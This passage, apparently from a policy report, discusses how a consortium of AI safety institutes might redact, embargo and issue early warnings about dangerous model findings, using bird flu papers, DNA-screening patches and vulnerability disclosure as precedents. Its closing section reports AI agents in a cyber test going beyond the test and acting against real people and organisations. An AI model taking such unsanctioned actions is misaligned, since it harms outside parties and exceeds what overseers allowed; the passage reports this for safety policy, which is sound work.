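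Bostrom lists these harms but does not weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. A consortium has to weigh the two, and the answer differs between parts of the same report. If testers find that a model can break into company networks, for example, the report could state that the danger exists, how large it is, how the testers demonstrated it, and how to repeat the demonstration.

A hospital that learns the danger exists can bring forward its software updates. An attacker learns which model to try, but may already know that from the developer's advertising. Knowing the size of the danger, such as three successes in ten attempts at a certain cost, helps the hospital decide how urgently to act. An attacker could learn most of this from a few trial runs.

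The risk of publishing starts to rise relative to the benefit when a report explains how the testers did it. Outside experts need to know the model version, the number of attempts and the scoring rules to judge the claim, and these details would help an attacker little. But a full description of the tools the testers gave the model could save an attacker weeks of work. Instructions for repeating the attack carry the most risk relative to their benefit. The developer can use them to repair its safeguards, but most hospitals could do nothing with them, and an attacker could use them the same day.

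Defenders benefit from a detail only if they can act on it. Experts disagreed about this point in the best-known dispute over withholding scientific results.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. Each team had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human flu. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that Fouchier had already announced the basic result at a conference, so it was too late to keep that result secret.

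The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review both papers. On 20 December 2011 the government announced that the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments (National Academies, *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza*, 2013). *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that all 23 members voted for this. The advice was not binding, but the journals and researchers went along with it. *Science* did so on the condition that there be a written plan for giving the missing parts to every responsible scientist who needed them.

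The government said it was working on a system, but it still had no working one by mid-February, when the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security and concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers.

One practical reason was that nobody had settled who would qualify for the details, which organisation would decide, or how laboratories in many countries, under different laws, would keep them confidential. The group did not think anyone could build such a system quickly enough. Some participants also pointed out that both teams had used standard methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Laboratories that monitored the virus could also use the list of mutations to recognise a dangerous strain.

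The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised papers, new data and a classified briefing. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some corrections. The vote on Fouchier's paper exactly met the two-thirds majority proposed here for releasing an attack detail.

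The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable near-term misuse, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as hoarding public health information. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's data could be misused immediately. They doubted that defenders would benefit soon, since existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

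Officially, the board changed its mind because the papers looked less dangerous and more useful than before. One member, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that the board also "couldn't make redaction work", because no agency was willing to pass the details to those who needed them. Both explanations are probably true. If Berns is right, some details became public partly because nobody had set up a way to share them privately, which is a poor reason to publish.

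The Dutch government also held that Fouchier needed a licence to send his manuscript to an American journal, because doing so counted as exporting sensitive technology under European rules. He disputed this but applied, and received the licence in late April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

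Export rules could also apply well before publication, when one member of the consortium sends working attack code to another. The consortium's lawyers should check the rules that apply to each member before testing starts.

### Repair first, then publish

A team led by Microsoft researchers later avoided most of these problems. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests with software that flags sequences resembling known toxins and viruses. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin on a computer, aiming to change its sequence but keep its structure. The screening software missed nearly all the redesigned versions. When the researchers brought a paper on this to a workshop that October, a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute it, according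 to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

They responded as a computer-security team would to an unpatched flaw, working in confidence for ten months with DNA companies, makers of screening software and others to develop patches. They also had to decide whom to tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included.

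The team posted a preprint on the process in December 2024. The main paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the patches.

Even then, the team did not publish everything. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how the team sorted its data and code into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, controls access. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The rules allow material to be declassified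 when the risk falls, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue. The team also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this work.

In July 2026 the team reported a harder test of four patched tools in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Two held up well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The team cites laboratory work with harmless proteins which suggests that current AI design tools may not be able to produce a protein that both works and evades patched screening. But they expect this kind of screening to weaken as the design tools improve. As with the *Science* paper nine months earlier, they left the sensitive data with IBBIS.

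One critic of this approach, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, saw the decision to withhold the software as further evidence that such defences are weak. None of the team's accounts gives the number of people who have asked for access or the number turned away, so outsiders can't tell how well the system serves legitimate researchers.

The process of deciding what to remove was also flawed. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA companies involved, said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) that reviewers' opinions varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. He said the most cautious could have outsized influence, because authors tend to keep removing material until every reviewer is satisfied. This in effect gave each reviewer a veto, which the two-thirds vote would prevent in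 a consortium.

The protein team had some advantages over the flu researchers. A fix existed, and the defenders who needed it were few and easy to find, since the DNA industry's main consortium has just over 40 members. The flu researchers had nothing to patch, and laboratories all over the world could have used their data.

If a jailbreak gets past the safeguards of a model that runs on its developer's own servers, that company can repair them, and the testers can withhold the method until it does. If a model can attack hospital networks, thousands of operators in many countries need to know, and no single repair will protect them. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so withholding a method only slows attackers down, though the extra time may still help defenders.

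### How much a public warning should reveal

Some people think a vague warning is nearly useless because nobody can check it or act on it. The WHO meeting supports the second reason, since surveillance laboratories needed to know the actual mutations to recognise a more transmissible strain of H5N1. A general statement that the virus could become more transmissible would not have helped them. Diggans also warned that too much caution can hold back research on countermeasures.

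*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025 for how fully they explained their context. The average score was 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 2. Reports averaged only 0.35 on the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 on matters such as how the testers were chosen and paid. The researchers assigned the scores by hand using their own template, so the exact figures are debatable. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing who paid for a test. Much of the vagueness in these reports therefore had little to do with security, and a consortium could remove it at almost no risk.

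Others think that merely revealing that a capability exists can guide attackers. The best evidence comes from al-Qaeda. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later its leader, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily such weapons could be made. But Holtcamp notes that al-Qaeda is thought to have tried and failed to acquire the means to make one in the early 2000s. This is only one case, but it suggests that a general warning can prompt an attempt and that a lack of know-how can still make it fail. That is a reason to withhold instructions and to avoid advertising how easy an attack would be.

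Some participants at the WHO meeting on the flu papers believed that experts could reconstruct the method from the conclusion. If they were right, removing the method protects very little, and only withholding the conclusion would work.

For most AI findings, though, hiding the conclusion would achieve little. Anyone can try a released model on a task, which is far easier than altering a virus in a laboratory, and developers announce many capabilities themselves. Attackers can't yet use an unreleased model, although news of the finding might encourage someone to steal it or a rival to copy it. But defenders may not start preparing until someone tells them about the danger.

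The exception is a finding so simple that stating it reveals the method. If testers discover that phrasing a request a certain way defeats a model's safeguards, anyone could repeat it after reading one sentence. Members can apply a version of the protein team's rule by asking how long a competent person would need to reproduce the result from the proposed sentence alone. If the answer is a few hours, they should disclose in the public report only that the safeguards failed, and how often, until the developer has repaired them. If it is several months, they can probably include the sentence.

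### Who receives what

The table gives a default for each part of a finding. It adds a fourth audience to ISED's three because hospital network operators and the makers of the software under attack often have the most to do, but are neither governments nor AI developers.

| Content | Public | Defenders who must act | Other institutes and vetted researchers | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the danger exists | Yes, in general terms if the statement reveals the method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
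| How large it is | Success rate, interval and cost | Same as the public, plus which kinds of system are at risk | Yes | Yes |
| How the testers showed it | ISED's five items and a general description of the task | The weaknesses that the attack used, and how to detect it | Full logs for institutes that sign or review; others apply | Full logs, without private test material |
| How to repeat it | No | Only what they need to test a repair | On application, preferably without taking a copy | The prompts and outputs needed for a repair |
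| Private test questions | A few examples | No | On application, to replicate the test | No |

These are only defaults, and any institute can ask for a vote to move an attack detail into or out of the public column. Directors can compare their views more easily if they all answer the same questions. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) describe a method developed at RAND in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. Reviewers rate the probability and impact of harm on five-point scales, and a grid converts the two ratings into one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Each director could submit these ratings with a vote, plus a third for how much defenders would gain. The ratings would still be opinions, but directors could see whether they disagreed about the likelihood of an attack, the damage it would do or the value of the warning.

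Before signing, members should also check that the redactions work. A specialist who has not seen the full report can spend a day trying to reconstruct the missing parts using a capable AI model. If the specialist succeeds, the institutes need to remove more or accept that the passage is effectively public.

The column for vetted researchers depends on someone to handle applications. The flu case shows that three months is too short to set this up after a finding has arrived, so the consortium should appoint a custodian before its first sensitive test. An outside non-profit like IBBIS has an advantage over a member institute, because freedom-of-information laws usually apply only to government bodies. The custodian also needs secure funding and a named successor, so that sensitive files still have an owner if the Network's purpose changes again.

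The custodian should answer each application within a fixed time, perhaps ten working days, and publish how many it approves and refuses. Institutes and researchers from countries outside the Network should be able to apply on the same terms. Otherwise the consortium will invite the suspicion that worried the NSABB's majority, that a few rich countries are keeping useful warnings to themselves.

### Marking redactions and ending them

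The institutes should mark their own redactions the same way they mark those a developer requests. Each mark would give the type of material withheld and a review date, such as "attack method withheld, review due 1 June 2027".

Attackers could use a marked redaction to work out where to look. Bostrom points out that secrets attract interest and that clumsy suppression often backfires. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, helped make it a bestseller. Using the same few labels in every report, including routine ones, would make any single redaction less conspicuous. Removing text silently would be worse than marking it, because readers would think the report was complete and misjudge the evidence.

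The register's keeper can publish a digital fingerprint of the full report alongside the redacted version, as it can for sealed register entries, so that readers can later check the restored passages.

Each redaction also needs an expiry date, because officials seldom get into trouble for keeping something secret too long. The right date depends on why the institutes withheld the passage:

- **A jailbreak or attack method that the developer can block.** Members vote again once an institute has confirmed that the repair works, or after six months if that comes first. The institute should also try the method on other developers' models, since a trick that works on one model often works on another.
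- **An attack method for an open-weight model.** No repair will reach every copy, so members vote again after a year. By then, defenders may have secured the systems at risk, or the method may be common knowledge.
- **A hazardous dataset.** Members review it every two years. Instructions for making a weapon may stay dangerous for decades, so some of these datasets will probably never become public.
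- **Private test questions.** These become public automatically when the institutes stop using the test, unless they are hazardous in themselves.

Members could reasonably choose other intervals. Releasing attack methods or hazardous datasets should require a new two-thirds vote, because under an automatic deadline working attack code could go online if somebody forgot to renew the restriction. Members would have to hold that vote by the review date, and the register would show the result and the reason for any extension. If the date passes without a vote, the material stays private and the register lists the review as overdue.

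## Setting the embargo and handling leaks

An embargo withholds a whole finding, rather than one passage, from everyone except named parties for an agreed period. Members may want one because they need time to check the finding, or because somebody else needs time to fix the problem it exposes.

### Time to check and time to repair

Physics collaborations use embargoes to protect the checking of results and to ensure that the whole group gets credit. Under the 2018 policy of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, invited speakers may show observational results only if they are already public or the council, or the executive committee on its behalf, has approved them. A student may not claim a detection in a thesis until the collaboration and the directorate of the LIGO Laboratory have officially announced it. If the analysis is controversial, the student can instead use "playground" data, on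 which members may try out methods.

These rules close the informal routes through which results tend to leak. A consortium could copy them almost unchanged, adding ministers' speeches to the list. If somebody breaks such an embargo, the collaboration may lose some credit or have to correct a false impression, but nobody gets hurt.

In computer security, an embargo protects people whose software has a flaw that its maker has not yet fixed. A leak can let attackers exploit the flaw while those people have no defence.

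The purpose of an embargo should determine when it ends. An embargo for checking ends when the members finish checking, within the four weeks the review calendar already allows. An embargo for repair needs a fixed end date, because the company doing the repair is often the party that most wants to delay publication. Members should record which kind they have agreed to. Otherwise a reluctant government can ask for more time to check and then, when that runs out, for more time to repair.

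### How computer security sets its clocks

The usual practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who maintain the software. They confirm the flaw and release a fix, and the finder then publishes the details. Under most policies, the finder also publishes if a deadline passes without a fix.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC) passes reports of software flaws from finders to software makers. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) adopted a rule, still in force, of disclosing every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes 45 days as already hard for a large organisation to meet. It allows earlier disclosure if attackers are using the flaw, and later disclosure if the fix requires changes to a technical standard or the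 core of an operating system.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in software made by Google and other companies, gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. From 2021 it added 30 days for users to install the fix, if the maker had released it within the 90 days. It dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explains that attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details once the patch is out creates a false sense of secrecy. AI has also made it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, so the 90 days will shrink too.

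Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced an even larger cut. The company reported that rediscovery was becoming more common as models improved, and that it no longer expected a flaw to stay private for three months.

| | Deadline after the first report | Extra time once a fix is out |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, since 2000 | 45 days | None stated |
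| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, new policy | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | None |
| Anthropic, for reports from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 30 days before full technical details |

Shorter deadlines help only if people can make and install repairs faster. In July 2026 Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 flaws, a record, and Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) warned that organisations may have only hours to install a patch once a flaw is public. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 629 that the projects had fixed. Some reports were only days old and others may have been false alarms, but the gap suggests that people are finding flaws faster than they repair them. Project Zero is shortening its deadline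 in steps because software makers told it that an immediate cut could expose users, and that companies unable to meet the new deadline might stop trying.

### Why the date should come first

For more than a decade before Project Zero began, its researchers let software makers decide when to publish flaws. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. In February 2015, Project Zero added a 14-day grace period to its 90-day disclosure deadline, for makers that had committed to finishing within it. Project Zero (2019, figures updated to July 2025) counts 1,927 flaws reported since then. Makers fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. That means they fixed 80% of the flaws that had missed the deadline within the next two weeks, which suggests that they were timing their work to the disclosure date.

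Project Zero collected these figures itself and had no control group. Google's size may also make its deadlines harder to ignore than those of ten government offices. Still, the contrast with the earlier period is large.

There is much less evidence for any particular embargo length. CERT/CC kept its 45-day deadline throughout the years that Project Zero allowed 90 days. Both policies set the deadline before anyone knows what the finding is or whom it will embarrass. A developer that wants longer has to ask openly for an exception, and an institute that publishes on the day is following a rule rather than choosing to confront the developer.

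OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) takes the opposite approach to flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software. It sets no strict timeline, and OpenAI usually publishes only with the maker's consent, although it may publish without consent if the maker fails to act. This flexibility may suit one company reporting to another, but in a consortium, governments would have to negotiate each publication.

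A deadline also needs somebody to enforce it. In November 2026 Anthropic admitted that some serious flaws had passed its 90-day deadline without publication, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been considerate to overworked volunteers, but a deadline that lapses quietly won't hurry anyone next time. In a consortium, the register's keeper should be responsible for the deadline and announce when it passes. Publication would then go ahead unless someone decided to delay it.

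Anthropic's ledger of flaws, which had 7,349 entries in early November, shows that a sealed register can work on a large scale. The company publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding before telling the maintainer about the flaw, and it reveals the project's name when the embargo ends. Withdrawn entries stay on the list and are marked as withdrawn.

### Meltdown and Spectre

In June 2017 researchers reported two sets of flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, in the way most modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. An attacker's program could use them to read someone else's passwords and other data. To fix the flaws, chipmakers and operating system makers had to change their products together. Project Zero extended its disclosure deadline to 216 days, one of ten extensions in about 2,100 cases, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018.

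Intel, AMD and Arm, which design the processors, learned of the Spectre and Meltdown flaws first, followed by Microsoft, Google, Apple and other large companies. Defense One's *China Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs Before the US* (2018) reports that chipmakers also notified many Chinese companies, including Huawei, and that witnesses told a Senate committee those companies had probably informed Chinese officials.

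The American government was not on the list, and Intel told US-CERT, the government's cyber-warning centre, only on 3 January. iTnews' *Intel kept US infosec officials in the dark about chip flaws* reports that Intel said it had waited because hackers had not exploited the flaws. CERT/CC heard nothing until the public websites went live. Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry* adds that the security team of FreeBSD, a free operating system, found out in late December and could not tell users when patches would be ready.

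The secret got out through the repairs to Linux, which programmers change in public. Willison (2018) pointed to their patches as the biggest clue, and one observer had noticed that the work looked like a security fix being rushed to meet a deadline. The Register, a technology news site, broke the story on 2 January, which forced the companies to publish the next day, according to SC Magazine. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) says the company published six days early because press reports and growing speculation had raised the risk of attack.

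Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the Senate committee that some of the patches stopped computers from starting and that one, for older versions of Windows, let any user take complete control (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). He attributed these problems to the complexity of the flaws and, in some cases, to a lack of time. He still considered the process reasonably successful, because rival companies had cooperated and large service providers had protected many users at once, but he thought it had leaned too far towards preventing leaks.

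### Ten governments with unequal access

A consortium can make the same mistake if two institutes test an unreleased model and the other eight governments learn of the danger from the news. Telling everybody everything would create a different problem, because each new recipient may leak. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking in any month, the chance of at least one leak within *t* months is

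1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ

If *p* is 1%, the chance of a leak among ten recipients is about 10% over one month and 45% over six months. With fifty recipients, the chance over six months is about 95%. The risk depends on the number of recipients multiplied by the number of months, so a group that doubles its list can keep the risk steady by halving the embargo. This agrees with Manion's advice that cases involving more parties need shorter embargoes.

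The 1% figure is invented, and well-chosen recipients might leak much less often. Over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks from organisations that CERT/CC had told in confidence, and of none from the American government's own cyber-response centres.

A government told about an attack before publication could use it as well as leak it. Some members of the Network have agencies that break into foreign computers, and a safety institute cannot guarantee what those agencies would do with a working attack. Manion suggests that companies could choose which governments to notify by how confident they are that each will respect the embargo and use the information only for defence.

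However, a government that is excluded can't prepare, and its officials will resent the exclusion. Senator Bill Nelson called the late notice about Meltdown and Spectre "inexcusable". A similar complaint arose in 2026 over Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's partners used its Mythos model to look for software flaws. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately pressed for findings to be shared more freely outside the programme, which excluded most financial supervisors.

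The best compromise is probably to give all ten governments the same short notice and only a few of them the dangerous details. Within five working days of the start of an embargo, one named contact in each institute would receive a few lines on the kind of danger, the kinds of system at risk and the date the embargo ends. The method would go only to people who must repair something, check the finding or build a defence. Before testing starts, the institutes need an agreement with the developer that permits this notice.

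Members should count those five days from the start of the embargo rather than back from the planned publication date. A Microsoft programme gives qualifying governments notice of flaws five days before disclosure. Meltdown and Spectre became public six days earlier than planned, so notice on that schedule would have arrived after the news.

### Why ministers should not get a preview

Institutes will face pressure to show a finished report to ministers a day or two early, so that they can prepare their answers. Until July 2017, British ministers and officials could see many economic figures from the Office for National Statistics up to 24 hours before the public. The economist Alexander Kurov and colleagues found that prices of currency and bond futures tended to move in the right direction before those figures came out, and that this drift largely disappeared after the office ended the previews.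 This is fairly strong evidence that the previews leaked information, though staff or advisers could have been responsible rather than ministers.

A report that a listed company's model has failed, or that a model can break into widely used software, could also move share prices. Ministers' offices should therefore receive it when the public does. A minister who has to act on the finding, for example by ordering hospitals to disconnect a system, counts as a defender and can be told earlier for that purpose. The keeper should log everyone who sees a report before publication and give each of them a copy with its own hidden mark.

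### The flaws repaired in 2025

AI developers and safety institutes have already used something like coordinated disclosure. In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described flaws that the American and British institutes had found in their systems. In each case, the institute told the company about the flaws, and the company fixed them before describing them publicly.

Some repairs took much more work than others. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that OpenAI fixed two flaws the American centre had found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. The British institute worked with OpenAI from May to August and found more than a dozen others. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that one problem was serious enough for Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching them.

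These cases show that a developer and a government tester can keep a flaw confidential until it is fixed. They are weaker evidence about deadlines, because neither account mentions one. They also concern flaws the companies were willing to describe, and the companies supplied most of the public detail. It is unclear what the institutes would have done if a developer had refused to fix a flaw or had preferred to say nothing. A consortium should agree with the developer to publish on the same day, so that the company's version is not the only one for the first week.

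### Where repair embargoes fail

Fixing a software flaw doesn't take away what the software is for, but a dangerous capability is usually part of what makes a model useful. A model that can find weaknesses in a company's network for its defenders can generally find them for attackers too. The developer can block certain requests, restrict who has access or delay the release, but the capability stays in the model.

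It is also hard to tell when such a repair is finished. A filter may stop the exact prompt that testers used but miss a slight variation. Even with ordinary software, Silvanovich reports, Project Zero often had to contact a maker several times to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. Project Zero's new deadline no longer depends on whether the flaw is fixed. A consortium has even more reason to end an embargo on a fixed date rather than wait for someone to declare a model safe.

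Once a developer has released a model's weights openly, it can't recall or fix the copies people have downloaded. An embargo agreed after that can only give defenders a few days to secure their own systems before more people learn what the model can do.

Keeping a capability secret also offers less protection as other developers catch up, which took DeepSeek about eight months according to CAISI. If members wait for a perfect safeguard and the embargo keeps hospitals uninformed for half of a similar period, the hospitals lose much of their time to prepare.

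Manion argued the opposite, that announcing a problem without offering a defence gives attackers an advantage. The argument is convincing for a flaw that a patch will soon fix. But the defence against a dangerous capability often consists of precautions that organisations can take only once they know of the danger. Whether to warn the public before an embargo ends is a separate decision from how long the embargo should last.

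### Rumours and leaked drafts

On 25 September 2015, eleven days after LIGO's detectors recorded their first gravitational wave, Lawrence Krauss, a physicist outside the collaboration, tweeted a rumour of a detection. On 11 January 2016 he tweeted that independent sources had confirmed it. The collaboration did not confirm the rumour, and announced the result on 11 February after finishing its review. Because LIGO was known to plant fake signals, even an accurate rumour of a signal left outsiders unsure whether the signal was real.

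In April 2011, somebody pasted the abstract of an internal note from the ATLAS collaboration into the comments of a physics blog. In the note, a few members reported more pairs of photons than expected at a mass of about 115 GeV, possibly from the Higgs boson. The collaboration had not reviewed the note. In May, ATLAS released an analysis with more data that showed no such excess, and in 2012 physicists found the Higgs boson at about 125 GeV.

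One leak was right and the other was wrong, and in both cases the collaboration did well to finish checking before endorsing anything. If a group denies false rumours but declines to comment on true ones, people soon learn to treat its silence as confirmation. The consortium should therefore answer every enquiry the same way, by saying that it does not discuss tests under review and that the register shows when the next reports are due.

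That reply is not enough if the leak contains something an attacker can use. Members can apply the same test as for redactions, which is whether a competent person could reproduce the result from the leak within a few hours. If so, the embargo should end, because it now mainly keeps defenders ignorant. A vague rumour that "a model failed a government test" should not end an embargo, or else anyone who wanted early publication, including a rival developer, could force it by talking to a reporter.

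### A rule for the consortium

The embargo starts when the testing institute sends the developer enough information to reproduce the problem. The institute must do this within three working days after a reader from another institute confirms the log, since otherwise it could postpone the start indefinitely. The embargo runs even if the developer does not reply. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* has a similar rule. If the company gets no reply within 15 days, it goes to an outside coordinator and still publishes on the original date.

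| Finding | Longest embargo | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons about method, or scores on public benchmarks | Until sign-off | Checking only |
| A safeguard flaw that one developer can repair on its own servers | 30 days | Repair |
| A safeguard flaw that affects several developers or needs a redesign | 45 days | Repair, and telling the other developers |
| A dangerous capability of an unreleased model | Until release or the final publication date in the agreement, whichever is first | Building safeguards and preparing defenders |
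| A dangerous capability of a released model, including one with open weights | Until sign-off, plus up to 14 days if named defenders need them | Protecting systems at risk |
| An unknown flaw in other software that a model finds during a test | 45 days for the flaw alone | Repair by the software's maker |

These lengths are judgements, based on the deadlines that security researchers are now adopting. A 30-day embargo should rarely delay anything, because the four-week review takes 28 of those days if both start together. When a developer is about to publish a model's weights, members should use the five-day review and aim to report before the weights are out. For the flaw in the last row, members can publish the report on the model but leave out the affected product. When an embargo ends, members can publish the report, but any attack method they have redacted stays out until its own review.

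Only the repair embargoes of 30 and 45 days can be extended. The party making the repair applies at least five working days before the embargo ends, describes what remains to be done and names a new date no more than 14 days later. The directors of all the institutes except the developer's home institute then vote, and an extension needs two-thirds of the votes cast. For a test that only two institutes may see, both have to agree, because either can insist on publishing the finding. If the vote fails, the report comes out on the original date. A second extension needs a second vote, and no repair embargo may exceed 90 days in total.

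Delay should need the larger majority because the interested parties will usually ask for it. Four stubborn directors could then refuse a developer that really needs another week, but that risk is tolerable because the public report would still omit the method.

Some events end an embargo early:

- **Somebody is using the flaw or capability to cause harm.** The members tell defenders at once and publish within seven days, the limit that Project Zero and Anthropic use for flaws under attack.
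- **Enough has leaked for a competent person to repeat the result within hours.** The members publish what they have checked within two working days, and mark the rest as unfinished.
- **The developer releases the model or publishes its own account.** The report comes out the same day if the signatory has signed it, and otherwise as soon as the review ends.
- **An institute confirms that a repair on the developer's servers works.** Users have nothing to install, so there is no need for the extra 30 days that software makers used to get.
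- **The developer asks for publication.** The finding still has to pass review.

The signatory has one working day to decide whether one of these events has happened, and records the reason on the register. Ten directors in different time zones could not reliably vote that quickly. If the signatory comes from the developer's home country, the deputy decides.

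## Issuing an early notice when waiting is dangerous

A four-week review and a 45-day embargo are safe only if nobody is harmed in the meantime. If people might be, a consortium needs to tell them something useful before it finishes checking, and it can do so with an early notice, which is a short public warning. Astronomers have a lot of practice with such notices because a collision between stars may glow for only a few days.

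### Alerts from gravitational-wave detectors

LIGO and Virgo review their papers for months, but their software also searches incoming data and sends out alerts so that astronomers can point telescopes at the right part of the sky. In the first two observing runs, from 2015 to 2017, only the dozens of astronomy groups that had signed confidentiality agreements received the alerts. The first alert went out two days after the signal of 14 September 2015.

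By 17 August 2017 the collaborations were much faster. They sent partners a notice about 40 minutes after the detectors registered two neutron stars (the dense remains of dead stars) spiralling into each other. Astronomers found the fading light from the collision in under eleven hours, and some 70 observatories studied it. The software had found the signal at only one site, because a burst of noise in the Louisiana detector made it miss the signal there, but people who checked the data saw that both American detectors had recorded it.

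The alerts have been public since April 2019, and most go out within minutes. Each includes an estimated false-alarm rate, which is how often noise alone would produce a candidate at least as strong. LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA's *Data Analysis* sets two thresholds for this rate. Software sends an alert for any candidate with a rate of at most two a day. An alert counts as "significant" if its rate within a single search is at most about one every six months. Because several searches run side by side, the whole system should produce roughly one false significant alert a month. People check the significant alerts but not the weaker ones, which the LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA public list hides by default.

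In the third run, from April 2019 to March 2020, LIGO and Virgo sent 80 public alerts and retracted 24, far more retractions than their estimates of the false alarm rate implied. An older version of IGWN's guide, *Data Analysis*, set a threshold of 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ false alarms per second, or about one in ten months. Five searches at that rate would produce only five or six false alarms in eleven months of observing. The estimates probably did not allow for new kinds of disturbance in the detectors, which is a good reason to have people check the alerts.

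Later analysis confirmed 44 of the 56 alerts that LIGO and Virgo had not retracted. Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics' *LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA Collaboration successfully wraps up its fourth Observing Run* (2025) reports roughly 250 candidates found in real time during the fourth run, which ended in November 2025. The fast searches also missed real events. A full analysis of the first part of that run found 128 significant events, about 50% more than the collaborations had announced live. A consortium should warn readers that the absence of a notice does not mean there is no danger.

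Most warning services could not survive retracting 30% of their alerts. Astronomers tolerate this many retractions partly because a false alarm wastes only some telescope time. They also see the estimated error rate beforehand, so the manager of a heavily booked telescope can ignore weak candidates. And retraction carries little shame, because it means only that someone has checked the candidate and it is "no longer considered a candidate of interest".

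Safety institutes would have a harder time issuing early notices than LIGO, which can estimate its false-alarm rate from its own data. A cyber test provides no such estimate, so an institute can give only the evidence level and the checks it has made. A false alarm would also do much more harm to a hospital that disconnects a system than to an astronomer who loses an evening of observing.

### What UK AISI published in August 2026

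In July 2026 UK AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped the tests within about an hour. Some agents had gone beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. A week later, on 4 August, UK AISI published its *Incident Report* (2026) alongside a longer technical report.

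Before publishing, the institute told GitHub, the code-hosting platform involved, and worked with it to clean up and notify the affected users. The institute told OpenAI, whose model was responsible for two of the actions, on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI published its own statement the next day.

The institute named both models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute gave the number of runs for each model, so readers can work out that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. It warned that the 19 actions belonged to a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* repeated this warning the same day.

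The institute added that it had seen few events, all under unusual conditions, and had found no resulting harm. It could not be sure whether the agents had identified their targets as real. It accepted that its own set-up had partly caused the events, and planned an outside review by METR.

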